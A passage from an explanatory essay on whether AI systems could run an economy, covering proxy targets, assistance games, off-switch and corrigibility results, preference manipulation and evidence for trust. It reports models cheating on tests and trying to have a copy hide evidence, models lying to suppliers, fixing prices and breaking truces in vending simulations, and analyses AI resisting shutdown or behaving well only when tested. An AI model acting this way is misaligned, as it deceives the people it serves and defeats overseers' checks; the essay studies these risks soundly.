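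An AI planner could avoid much of this by ordering each sheet of steel by thickness and each sofa by size, instead of setting totals in tonnes. But a sofa made to the exact size ordered can still be uncomfortable, so the planner would also need some measure of comfort. Replacing the managers with the AI would not solve the problem either. If the AI ran the steel mill and were scored in tonnes, it would have the same reason to make the sheet too heavy.

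### Health costs in place of health needs

A more recent case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers offer extra help to patients with complicated illnesses and use algorithms to decide who should get it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that was in wide use. It covered 70 million patients a year, according to slides about the research from SCAN Health Plan.

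The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, which was a prediction of how much their care would cost. Sick people usually cost more, and insurers already have the figures, so cost seems a sensible proxy for need. But Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them when they were equally ill. One patient with five chronic conditions might see specialists regularly and cost $8,000 a year, while another with the same conditions has trouble getting appointments and costs $5,000. An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will offer the extra help to the first.

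Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Nobody had gamed the measure, and the algorithm predicted costs well. A more accurate algorithm with the same target would have made the same mistake, because the target measured money instead of need, as in the choice between orchids and insulin.

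Once the researchers had found the cause, the remedy was fairly simple. They worked with the software's developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. In 2024 the US government adopted a rule requiring health-care providers and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools. But the researchers could find the bias only because they had separate records of how ill the patients were; with only cost data, the algorithm would have looked accurate.

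### What current AI models do

In 2022, this sort of manipulation by language models was mostly a prediction. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published that year, studied the effects of training a language model hard on an imperfect score. It noted that its models were not powerful enough to manipulate the score deliberately, but warned that more capable ones might be.

The clearest recent evidence concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced in June 2026. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested the model on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests its work would have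 to pass. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The cheating made it nearly impossible to measure how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on how it counts the cheating.

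| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures reliable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally uses the first method, which puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Looking only at whether the tests passed would have overestimated the newer model's ability by a factor of more than 20.

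METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence. Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledges some cheating in its documentation.

This evidence has limits. METR says the wording of its instructions may affect how often models cheat. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR finds some reassurance in the results because OpenAI's monitoring caught the behaviour. METR would be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

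GPT-5.6 Sol is not an isolated case. Marklund and colleagues cite *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass is a sign of cheating, and leading models pass some of the tasks.

None of these models was running an economy, and software tests are unusually easy to exploit. A passed test is only a computer record, while people can eventually check whether a hospital that a planner reports has been built. But an AI planner would produce or process many of the statistics that determine its score, such as unemployment, pollution and waiting times. It could sometimes raise the score more easily by changing the method for counting the unemployed than by finding them jobs.

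### Would a superintelligence know what people meant?

A superintelligence would surely know that people who asked for more output did not want to choke. Some people conclude that only a stupid machine would make the mistake of following an instruction so literally.

An AI can understand what people want without being motivated to provide it. A good tax adviser knows what the legislature was trying to tax and uses that knowledge to help clients avoid paying. Similarly, a planner whose goal is output could predict that people would object to air pollution and treat their objections as an obstacle to plan around. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to hide its behaviour are some evidence of this, since it is hard to see why a model would conceal something unless it had some grasp that people would object.

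The objection is still partly right. Many of the difficulties come from assuming that people must write down everything they value before the AI starts. A superintelligence could work out much of the list itself from books, conversations and what people do. It would then know that air, quiet streets and breeding herds are on the list, and could far more easily keep such unmentioned attributes unchanged. This would also weaken the argument of Marklund and colleagues, which is about a goal that people fix before the AI learns about the world. Given a short instruction to do what people would want, the AI could use everything it later discovers about them.

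For that to work, the instruction has to become the AI's actual goal. It would then stop at 80 units of output and ask whether people wanted to give up any of their air. If its only goal were output, it would have no reason to ask, since the answer could only lower its score.

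## An AI that learns what people want and accepts correction

An AI planner could aim to do what people want while treating its own idea of what that is as a guess. It would have a reason to watch what people do, ask them questions, and stop when they object. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and several colleagues developed this approach as the main alternative to writing out the AI's whole objective in advance.

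### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the approach as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. It works like this:

1. Chance picks the human's goal and the starting state of the world.
2. The human knows the goal. The robot knows only how likely each possible goal is.
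3. Both look at the state of the world and choose an action.
4. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's goal.
5. Each sees what the other did, the robot revises its guess about the goal, and they go back to step 3.

The robot always aims to get as much reward as possible for the human, and only its guess about what the human finds rewarding changes. A robot that watches somebody make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for her, not to want coffee for itself.

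In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the person is Lena, who values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would learn only that she prefers paperclips, so it would make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot can conclude that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Lena teaches and the robot learns without being told to, because both do better when the robot knows what she wants.

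The lesson works only if the robot expects Lena to be teaching. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes, what a robot learns from an action depends on the human's whole strategy for choosing actions. A worker of 30 who saves nothing may not care about being poor at 70, or may care a great deal and be bad at saving. A planner that assumed people always act on their goals would conclude that the worker doesn't care, and cut pensions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows mathematically that inferring goals from behaviour is highly sensitive to such mistakes. It also argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of mistakes. More intelligence would help a planner build a better model, but behaviour alone can fit several goals.

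### A personal assistant for every citizen

Parson compares Mini-Max to Russell's proposal. Mini-Max is the assistant that would report each citizen's considered preferences to the economy-wide planner. Its reports would cover only how a person's purchases, work and exposure to other people's pollution affect their wellbeing.

In an assistance game with one human, that person has no reason to lie, because the robot serves nobody else. But an economy has millions of people with competing wants, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that people who share a robot may mislead it to get a better result for themselves. Suppose two patients need 6 and 4 hours of home nursing, and the planner divides 10 hours in proportion to what their assistants report. If the first assistant reports 12 hours and the second reports truthfully, the first patient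 gets 7.5 hours and the second gets 2.5.

Fickinger and colleagues study a version in which people show what they want by making choices and living with the results, so lying leaves them worse off. Purchases work this way, but reports from a Mini-Max do not. Parson calls the assistant the guardian of a person's welfare, and a loyal guardian might exaggerate what that person wants. The government could require every assistant to run the same honest program, but then people would have a reason to mislead their own assistants. A planner would therefore do well to rely on purchases where it can, and to use assistants mainly where purchases are a poor guide, as with the gambler who wants to stop.

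### What a contract leaves out

Even a planner that has learned a lot about people will face situations that nobody has shown it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's objective function to a contract. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it omits that the farmer need not deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, and that the buyer need not pay for rotten peas. People cannot foresee everything, and writing down even what they can foresee would cost too much. Courts and customs fill the gaps with *implied terms*, obligations that both sides accept although the contract does not mention them.

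Suppose a contract pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase is in the way. She walks around it because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot that earns points only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. A rule about vases would not be enough. If the boxes contain equipment for injured patients, the worker should probably break the vase to save time, unless the patients consider it sacred and believe breaking it would make them worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want an AI that can work out what a community's rules imply in a new case, rather than one that has a fixed list of the community's values.

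A planner with this ability could do a lot with a short instruction. If its goal was to cut hospital costs, it could predict that courts, doctors and the public would all object to closing an island's only maternity ward. But the worker avoids the vase partly because somebody can punish her, and a planner that controlled the courts' budget would face less risk of punishment. Custom also offers little guidance on some things only an AI planner could do, such as moving half a country's workers into new trades within a year.

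The parties to a contract sometimes leave terms open on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. People could do the same with an AI planner's goal, if the planner lets them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that an AI expecting a change to its goal may withhold information to prevent the change.

### What people would want if they knew more

The most ambitious proposal is to base the AI's goal on what people would want if they were wiser. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his request without giving him what he wants.

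Yudkowsky would have the AI allow for flaws in people's character as well as gaps in their knowledge. It would predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together. It would act where those predicted wishes agree. If Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would later be horrified by what he had done, the decision does not count as what he really wants.

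The AI would also estimate how far to trust its predictions. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability in a person's future wishes *spread* and contradictions among them *muddle*. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person today. A strong, consistent wish of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and muddled wish of 60%. The AI would need more agreement to push humanity towards a particular future than to prevent a disaster. If the predictions were too chaotic, it would ask a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

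This might settle some disputes about an economy's goal. Hana, Ivo and Jun might agree about growth, equality and the environment once they knew what each policy would do. If they still disagreed, the planner should leave the choice open. A problem arises when the planner says people would agree to something they now reject. If it announced that everyone would, on reflection, want to give up private cars, drivers could not tell whether it understood them better than they understood themselves or had made a mistake.

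Yudkowsky thinks that when one person is helping another, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter. He does not think a very powerful AI should carry out every wish a person insists on, because the result might be catastrophic. That caution is reasonable when people ask the AI to act, but requests to stop are usually much less dangerous, and an AI that is unsure of its goal can have a reason to accept them.

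### The off-switch calculation

An AI is *correctable* (researchers usually say *corrigible*) if it lets its users change its goal or switch it off without working against them. A planner with a fixed goal, such as raising output, has a reason to resist correction, since it cannot pursue that goal while switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the goal can instead give an AI a reason to accept correction.

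Suppose an AI planner could flood a valley to make a reservoir. It estimates an 80% chance that people would value the water more than the valley, making the project worth +10, and a 20% chance that the loss of the valley would make it worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0. The planner can build at once, drop the project, or propose it and wait while people decide whether to veto it.

Building at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 on average. If the planner waits, and people know what the valley means to them, they will allow the project when it is good and veto it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The planner does better by its own standard if it leaves the decision to them.

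The general result is

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action to people and E means the average over everything the AI considers possible. The left side is the value of waiting, because an informed human gets whichever is larger, U or 0. That can never be less than U or less than 0, so its average cannot be less than the average of either. The advantage of waiting is the smaller of two amounts, the average gain from good outcomes (0.8 × 10 = 8) and the average loss from bad ones (0.2 × 20 = 4). It is above zero whenever the AI thinks that both are possible.

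The argument depends on the human's reasons for vetoing. If lightning had a 50% chance of stopping the project, whether it was good or bad, waiting would be worth only 2, and the planner would put up a lightning rod. The argument also assumes that the planner already wants to serve people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that making an AI pursue a human's goal is a difficult unsolved problem.

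### When waiting stops being worthwhile

People also make mistakes. If they make the wrong decision about the reservoir with probability *e*, whether the reservoir is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is better than building at once only if they are wrong less than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

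A planner that learns more about people will tolerate fewer mistakes and shorter delays, because it has less to gain from asking.

| Planner's estimate of the chance of harm | Building at once | Waiting for a perfect veto | Waiting is better if people err less than | Waiting is better if delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% | 4 |
| 2% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 3.9% | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% | 0.02 |

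The last two columns show the effects of errors and delay separately. With both, waiting becomes unattractive sooner. A planner that makes millions of decisions a day could not wait for people to approve each delivery of bread.

An AI that asks about everything can also get worse answers. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI that knows things its human supervisor does not, and penalizes both asking and checking. If the AI asks only when it sees a warning sign, the supervisor knows from the question to be careful. If it always asks, the supervisor cannot tell the suspicious proposals from the others and may reject good ones too.

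Making the planner permanently unsure of itself is not a good remedy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an AI with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, which in an economy is enormous. But a planner that is too certain is dangerous, because it will interpret a correct veto as a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, an AI needs some uncertainty to leave its off switch alone.

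A small programming error can make an AI confident and wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a risky action that is worth either 2 or −50 to a human, with equal odds, and a safe one worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so the AI calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It then prefers that action whichever goal it thinks the human has, even if it is ordered to shut down. In half of these cases, or 5% of all cases, the action is really worth −50, and the human loses 50 because the AI ignores the order. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the human can gain even if everything else goes well.

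A shutdown command that works regardless of the AI's calculations fixes this example. The human orders the safe action and switches the AI off if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But the AI may find a way around the switch, and Carey shows that rewarding it for accepting shutdown is unreliable. If the reward is large, the AI shuts itself down even when it is working properly. If the reward only matches what the AI would have gained by continuing, even a tiny benefit from dismantling the switch is enough to make it do so. Carey concludes that uncertainty about the goal cannot replace a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, carefully checked piece of code.

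*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why an AI might not defer to people. It might not value learning at all, or it might value learning but doubt that it would learn what they actually prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their result assumes the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about the goal. An AI could learn in other ways. For example, a superintelligence might disable the switch, study people's letters about the valley, and then decide for itself. The result is therefore more reassuring about a new planner that still has a lot to learn than about one that thinks it has finished learning.

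### An off switch that nobody can afford to use

In the reservoir example, people can stop the project without losing anything. Suppose instead that they can stop it only by pausing the whole planner, which would interrupt food, power and pay and cause a loss of 100. Even if they knew the reservoir was harmful, they would let it go ahead, because losing 20 is better than losing 100. Waiting for their decision would then be worth 4, no more than building at once, so the switch would be useless even if the planner obeyed it perfectly.

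Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, the ability to decide in practice. A legislature might keep the formal authority to switch off a planner long after losing the real authority. In Asimov's story, people lost real authority without a coup, because they had come to depend on the Machines.

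If fallback arrangements reduced the cost of a pause from 100 to 5, people would stop the harmful reservoir, and waiting for their decision would be worth 7. The arrangements would have to cover the services that people cannot do without:

- **Single decisions:** People can reject one project without stopping the rest. The planner then continues with the last plan they accepted.
- **Food and medicine:** Warehouses hold enough to last until people can organize deliveries themselves. If that takes twenty days, ten days' supplies are not enough.
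- **Power:** Engineers can run the grid from control rooms that do not need the planner, supplying hospitals and waterworks first.
- **Pay:** A separate payment system can send everybody last month's income again, and shops still accept cash.
- **Skills:** Each region runs without the planner for a week every year. This keeps people in practice and shows what a longer pause would cost.
- **Information:** An independent statistical office collects its own figures, so the people deciding whether to stop the planner do not have to rely on its account of itself.

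All of this costs money, and a full warehouse and an engineer's week of practice count as waste under a formula that rewards output. The theorem on omitted values suggests that a capable planner would eventually use up both the stock and the practice time, so the law would have to set them as constraints that the planner cannot trade away.

Pigovian Max would be much easier to switch off than Quantity Max, because the government could freeze its taxes at their latest rates while firms kept trading and paying wages. The pollution charges would slowly become outdated, but the shutdown wouldn't cause immediate food shortages. Parson also suggests a more limited planner that would supply capital to firms alongside private investors. If it failed or people shut it down, firms could still raise money from those investors. A competing institution is probably a better fallback than an emergency plan,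 because people already use it every day.

### A planner that changes what people want

An AI could leave its off switch alone and still avoid correction by making people content with what it does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems whose actions change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. In its main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. He hates the first exposure and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure +100. Leaving him alone scores 0. If the AI keeps showing him the theories, the total is 0 after two rounds, 100 after three and 800 after ten. An AI whose goal is to maximize the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time of each round will therefore convert him whenever it looks more than two rounds ahead.

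A planner could do the same with housing. Suppose 100 families rate their flats at 4 and houses with gardens at 8. The planner has 1,000 units to spend and a house costs 50, so it could move 20 families and raise total satisfaction by 80. If it instead spent 10 per family on advertisements, films and advice from personal assistants that made people rate their flats at 7, total satisfaction would rise by 300.

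| Policy | Families who get a house | Gain by people's new ratings | Gain by their original ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build houses | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Persuade people to like flats | 0 | 300 | 0 |

(The first row assumes that building houses does not change anybody's ratings.)

Using the original ratings would make the planner build houses, but it would also prevent people from changing their minds for good reasons. Some families might find they liked living near their friends, but the planner would keep trying to move them out. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. They also describe Derek, who wants above all to become a poet but would hate the life. An AI that served his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write, even though he would rate every day of it at −10. Asking people again does not reliably help, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would ask for more conspiracy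 theories.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences count. Using people's final preferences gives the AI even more reason to manipulate people. Making the AI ignore the future removes some incentives but creates others. For example, a website optimized only for the next click will run misleading headlines that later drive readers away. They classify coherent extrapolated volition as *privileged reward*, which means picking one set of preferences as correct, and somebody must still justify that choice.

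Carroll and colleagues also propose that an AI should act only if every version of the person, before and after any influence, would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. This rule excludes converting Bob. It may also exclude almost everything else, since an action is blocked if even one possible version of the person objects. None of the eight methods works well everywhere, because each is either too cautious or leaves room for harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since teachers and friends influence people acceptably without having solved this problem.

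A planner cannot entirely avoid influencing what people want, because even a tax on cigarettes changes habits. But a government could forbid the planner to spend resources on changing how people rate its work, and could keep schools, news media and personal assistants out of its control. The government could also withhold a new policy from a randomly chosen group of towns for a few years, then compare what people wanted there and elsewhere. The comparison would show whether the policy had changed people's wants, but not whose wants were better.

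### Correctable, or good without supervision?

The case for a correctable planner is that people will probably make mistakes when they build it and can fix them later. They do not need to get every weight and definition right at the start. They can stop a project that looks wrong even if they cannot explain what is wrong with the formula.

The main reply is that a correctable planner serves whoever controls it. A dictator could make it restrict his opponents' food as easily as a legislature could make it change pollution charges. This is a more extreme form of the danger of capture, because the planner would do work for which a dictator now needs thousands of willing officials. Supporters of correctability can answer that several independent institutions should have to approve any change to the planner's goal, and that any one of them should be able to pause the planner. But this protects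 people only while those institutions remain independent.

Correctability is also hard to build. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems about AI agents that pursue goals competently. They suggest that agents that meet some harmless-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. *Corrigibility Transformation* offers a method for modifying any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts updates. It proves that the AI will shut down when asked, but not that the shutdown will be harmless. The original goal must already account for the harm a shutdown could do, which for an economic planner means hungry people and hospitals without power.

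Training might make an AI accept correction even without a perfect formula. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown could make accepting correction a stable trait. It is uncertain whether the trait would last in situations unlike those in training. An AI planner would meet many such situations, because nobody can rehearse running a whole economy.

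A planner that acts on good values of its own could refuse a dictator's orders. It would not starve a minority even if a majority voted for that, or close the bakeries even if a drug company bribed an official to order it. It could also keep long-term promises that each new government would be tempted to break. These would be large advantages if people could be sure that its values were good.

The main reply is that people cannot be sure the planner's values are good. A planner with slightly wrong values would resist correction as firmly and confidently as one with good values, and its mistake might last as long as it did. Good values would also leave room for moral progress, and people who could no longer change the planner would have to hope that its values did so. Giving up control of a planner with bad values is therefore a worse error than keeping control of one with good values, because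 people may have no way to regain control, whereas wrongly overruling a good planner loses some of its benefit each time. This favors keeping the planner correctable as long as the people in control are tolerable and nobody can reliably check its values.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them, for now, to prioritize not undermining human oversight over their broader ethical judgement. Anthropic treats this as insurance in case training has given a model bad values, and treats good values as insurance in case the commitment to oversight fails. A model may object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie or sabotage work to escape correction. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, relies more on ranking whose instructions count. Under the Spec, models should not adopt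 goals beyond those given by the instructions and the Spec itself. Both positions are much closer to correctability than to independence, but neither was written for an AI that governs an economy.

Anthropic's compromise, in which the AI may refuse to act but may not resist being stopped, would suit a planner better than either extreme. The planner could refuse to cut off a minority's food and still let people switch it off. But a planner's refusals could do more damage than a chatbot's, because a chatbot's user can usually go elsewhere. If a planner that ran every farm and power station refused to carry out a new tax law, the effect would be like a general strike. Its refusals would be safe only if people could do the work without it.

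## What evidence would justify trusting such a system

How much control people should keep over an AI planner depends on how sure they can be that it is competent and that its aims are good. A competent planner can find good plans and carry them out, and a record of good results is strong evidence of this ability. If a planner has kept a region's pharmacies stocked for ten years, people can reasonably rely on it to stock them next year, provided that conditions stay similar and the planner keeps trying.

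The same record is weak evidence about aims, because a planner that only wanted to stay in charge would also keep the pharmacies stocked. Evidence about aims has to come from situations in which a good planner and a bad one would behave differently, or from examining the planner's internal workings. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives a small-scale example of assessing performance and aims separately. The company, which tests AI systems, was running seven real vending machines with AI managers. It monitored how well the managers did the job and, separately, whether they deceived people, sought power or scammed customers.

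### When handing over is worth the risk

Suppose a good planner would gain society an amount G compared with carrying on as before, a bad one would lose it L, and the chance that the planner is bad is p. Handing over the economy pays on average only if

(1 − p) × G − p × L > 0, which means p < G / (G + L)

If L is twenty times G, p must be below 1/21, or about 4.8%, so being 90% sure of the planner would not be enough. L could well be that large relative to G, because a good planner would be improving an economy that already feeds most people, while a bad one might do irreversible damage.

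The rule compares handing over now with never handing over, but people can also wait. Suppose five years of research would reveal for certain whether the planner was bad, but the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth of G. With p at 2%, handing over now is worth 0.98G − 0.02 × 20G = 0.58G, while waiting is worth 0.98 × 0.9G, or about 0.88G. In this example, handing over now is better than waiting only if p is below about 0.5%, rather than 4.8%. Real research would not give a certain answer, so the advantage of waiting would be smaller.

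Nobody can measure G, L or p for a planner that doesn't exist, but the rule still shows two ways to make a handover safer. People can find evidence that lowers p, or they can limit the damage a bad planner could do, which lowers L. If L were only twice G, a handover would be worthwhile for any p below one in three.

### How much a clean test record proves

If a system fails in a fraction f of trials, the chance that it passes all of n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. For 300 trials and a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so 300 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, after n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n.

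Even a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day for a planner that made a million decisions a day. Showing that it fails less than once in a million decisions would take about three million trials without a failure. Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. Showing with the same confidence that a planner causes a disaster less than once a century would take 300 years of running it without one. A one-year trial in 300 towns could replace this, but only for the kinds of disaster that can happen in one town.

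The arithmetic also assumes that the trials resemble the real task and that the system behaves the same way in both. A bad planner that recognizes a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that the planner is bad. Suppose also that a good planner never misbehaves, while a bad one misbehaves in 1% of trials if it can't recognize the tests and in none if it can.

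| Chance that a bad planner can recognize the tests | Suspicion after 300 clean trials | Suspicion after 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | almost 0% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 11.6% | 11.1% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

If a bad planner could not recognize the tests, 300 clean trials would be enough to get below the 4.8% threshold, but if there is an even chance that it would recognize them, running ten times as many makes almost no difference. People would do better to spend the money on making tests harder to recognize, or on evidence that doesn't depend on behaviour.

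### An AI with a shop

Nobody has put an AI in charge of an economy, but several AIs have run very small businesses. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs had one run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which started with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The AI, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work.

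Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and it gave employees a 25% discount although nearly all its customers were employees. For a time it claimed to be a person and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering goods, an episode Anthropic could not fully explain.

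In the second phase, newer models ran the business with better tools, and it expanded to New York and London. Money-losing weeks became rare. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. But Claudius was still easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, a kind of contract US law has banned since 1958, until an employee stepped in. It also believed an employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that one of his colleagues was the new chief executive. *Wall Street Journal* reporters who tested Claudius in their newsroom found ways to get free goods out of it.

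Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like friends instead of shopkeepers. The mistakes were therefore mostly failures of competence by 2025 models, and they are weak evidence about whether a later AI could run a shop. The improvement between the two phases suggests that such failures become rarer as models and tools improve.

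### Higher profits and worse conduct

Later models have shown the opposite combination in Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulation of the same sort of business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, handling stock, prices, daily fees and suppliers who may try to exploit it, and its score is averaged over five runs. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the AI starts with $500 and is scored only on its final bank balance.

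Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182. In a version called the Arena, several AIs run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In a July round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

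Opus 5 invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It noticed that fixing prices could break US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. Across six Arena runs, it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds. It also broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. If these truces were agreements to keep prices high, customers may have gained when Opus 5 broke them, but nobody could have relied on its word.

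Conduct has not improved steadily from one model to the next. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less than earlier models and found no deception like theirs, but the model also earned less. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a partial return to the earlier behaviour. Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate his prices. In separate business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

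| Model | Earnings | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $8,000 alone | Deceived suppliers and formed a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Less than earlier models | Some price-fixing, no deception found |
| Claude Opus 5 | About $11,200 alone, $7,000 in the Arena | Deceived suppliers, joined price-fixing schemes, broke 11 truces |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About $7,400 in the Arena | Broke 2 truces |

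The Arena results don't show that honesty generally lowers earnings, despite the drop for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol earned slightly more than Opus 5 while breaking far fewer truces. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays Sam Altman's claim that, in an earlier contest, GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman heads the company that makes GPT-5.5, so his claim deserves some caution.

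The set-up encourages misconduct. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports that the instructions told the AI to do "whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation, reports that the Arena instructions for Claude Mythos Preview also threatened the least profitable agents with shutdown. A model that lies under these instructions might not lie under gentler ones. But an AI planner would also have a score to maximize, and the AIs in these tests knew enough about law and honesty to recognize what they were doing.

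Manthorpe adds that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret. It may have lied because it thought no real supplier would suffer, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. The test could also miss the danger in another model that behaves well because it suspects someone is watching.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government launched Diella in January 2025 as a virtual assistant that helped citizens use public services online. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his cabinet responsible for public procurement, the state's purchase of goods and services from private firms. He said that Diella would gradually take over decisions on tenders and that this would make them completely free of corruption.

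The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. A presidential decree had made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so legally a human still held the office. When the government announced the plan, it did not explain how humans would oversee Diella or how it would prevent anyone from manipulating the system.

In December 2025, a court ordered house arrest for the head and deputy head of the state agency that had developed Diella, while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated them on suspicion of rigging tenders. The case shows why replacing officials with software would not be enough to end corruption, since people still build the software, supply its data and write the conditions of each tender. It is not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella.

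A tender is also a good test of an AI's competence, because auditors can compare the prices the state pays before and after the AI takes over. A fair trial would have assigned some contracts to Diella and similar ones to officials at random, then published the results. The government should have gathered this evidence before giving Diella a ministerial title.

### What developers know about their models' aims

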